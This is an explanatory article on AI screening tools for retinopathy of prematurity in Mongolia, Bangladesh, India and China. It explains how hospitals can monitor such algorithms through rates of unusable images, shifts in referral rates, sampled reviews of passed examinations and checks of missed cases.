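| Place or product | Role | Camera | Accuracy reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ulaanbaatar, Siloam's algorithm | Assists ophthalmologists | Not named for the hospital | None |
| Dhaka, Siloam's algorithm | Planned for May 2026 | Not named | None |
| Remidio's on-device tool | Highlights possible disease | Neubo 130 | None in the launch report |
| Jiangsu Province Hospital, Nanjing | Trial use | Not named | 95% accuracy |

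In Ulaanbaatar, the National Center for Maternal and Child Health uses Siloam's algorithm to support its ophthalmologists. By mid-May 2026, staff had done more than 270 examinations of more than 170 babies. Orbis International reports that results now take seconds, whereas a specialist used to need days to review the images. It does not report how often the algorithm and the doctors disagreed, or how many babies needed treatment.

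If the hospital uses a RetCam, the closest published evidence is the earlier test of i-ROP DL on Mongolian images, in which the algorithm performed well. The programme has also trained doctors in remote provinces to photograph babies with cameras attached to phones and send the pictures to Ulaanbaatar. It is unclear from the announcement whether the algorithm also reads these pictures. If it does, the RetCam result is a poor guide to how well it will work on them. The first babies in Dhaka were due to be screened the same month, but there seems to be no public report of how that went.

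Remidio's algorithm runs on the camera without an internet connection. It draws a heatmap over the border of the vascularised retina and any stage lesion, so it detects the ridge. BioSpectrum India's *Remidio unveils Neubo 130, a breakthrough in AI-enabled retinal imaging for newborns* (2025) describes a camera with a 130° view and software that also helps sort babies by plus disease. Selling the camera and algorithm together avoids the problem of an unfamiliar camera, at least until the company changes the sensor or lens, but it doesn't address differences between infants.

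The Nanjing model had been in trial use for over a year by November 2026, on more than 1,000 cases, according to *一张眼底图像筛出早产儿视网膜病变* by the news outlet 紫牛新闻 (2026). Its reported accuracy of 95% is hard to interpret because it doesn't distinguish missed cases from false alarms. One of the hospital's ophthalmologists said nearly 20% of preterm babies develop ROP. Among 1,000 preterm babies, 95% accuracy means 50 errors. Sensitivity would be 100% and specificity about 94% if all 50 were false alarms, but sensitivity would be only about 75% if all 50 were missed cases.

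That difference matters because the hospital wants to offer the model to clinics without retinal specialists. A pediatrician there would be less able to spot a missed case than the ophthalmologists in Nanjing.

### What should a hospital monitor?

A hospital that adopts an algorithm should first track how many examinations end without a usable result. A rise could come from a new photographer, a dirty lens or a software update. If the usual rate is 10% and the hospital does 200 examinations a month, the monthly figure would mostly vary between about 6% and 14% by chance alone, but the hospital should investigate a rise to 20%.

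A change in the referral rate can be a sign that the scores have shifted. In this invented example, 60 of 1,000 examinations show more-than-mild ROP, and the algorithm at first meets both of Siloam's 85% targets. The hospital then replaces its camera, and every score drops.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 85% | 50% |
| Specificity | 85% | 98% |
| Examinations referred | 192 | 49 |
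| Referrals that show disease | 51 (27%) | 30 (61%) |
| Examinations passed | 808 | 951 |
| Passed examinations that show disease | 9 (1.1%) | 30 (3.2%) |

The fall from 192 referrals to 49 is a warning, although an ophthalmologist who saw only the referrals would think the algorithm had improved. A referral rate can also change because the nursery is treating different babies, so staff should compare it with birth weights and gestational ages before concluding that the camera caused the change.

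To measure the missed cases, a specialist can read a random sample of the passed examinations. A sample of 300 would include about three with disease before the change and nine or ten after it. A sample of 50 would be too small because in most months it would include one case or none, whether before or after the change. The specialist could find missed cases faster by also reading the examinations that scored just below the threshold, but should count those separately because they would exaggerate the overall miss rate.

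The hospital should also look back at every earlier result for each baby who needs treatment. If the algorithm never flagged the baby, that is a serious miss, even if a doctor caught the disease in time. This review works only if the hospital hears about babies treated elsewhere after they go home. Cases also build up slowly. At the Canadian rate of 7 or 8 babies treated per 100 screened, a unit that screens 200 babies a year would have only about 15 to review. Hospitals with the same camera and software version could combine their cases to spot a problem sooner.

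Doctors using an assistive tool can record their diagnosis before and after seeing its score. The hospital can then count how often doctors changed their diagnosis, and how often later examinations showed that the change was right.
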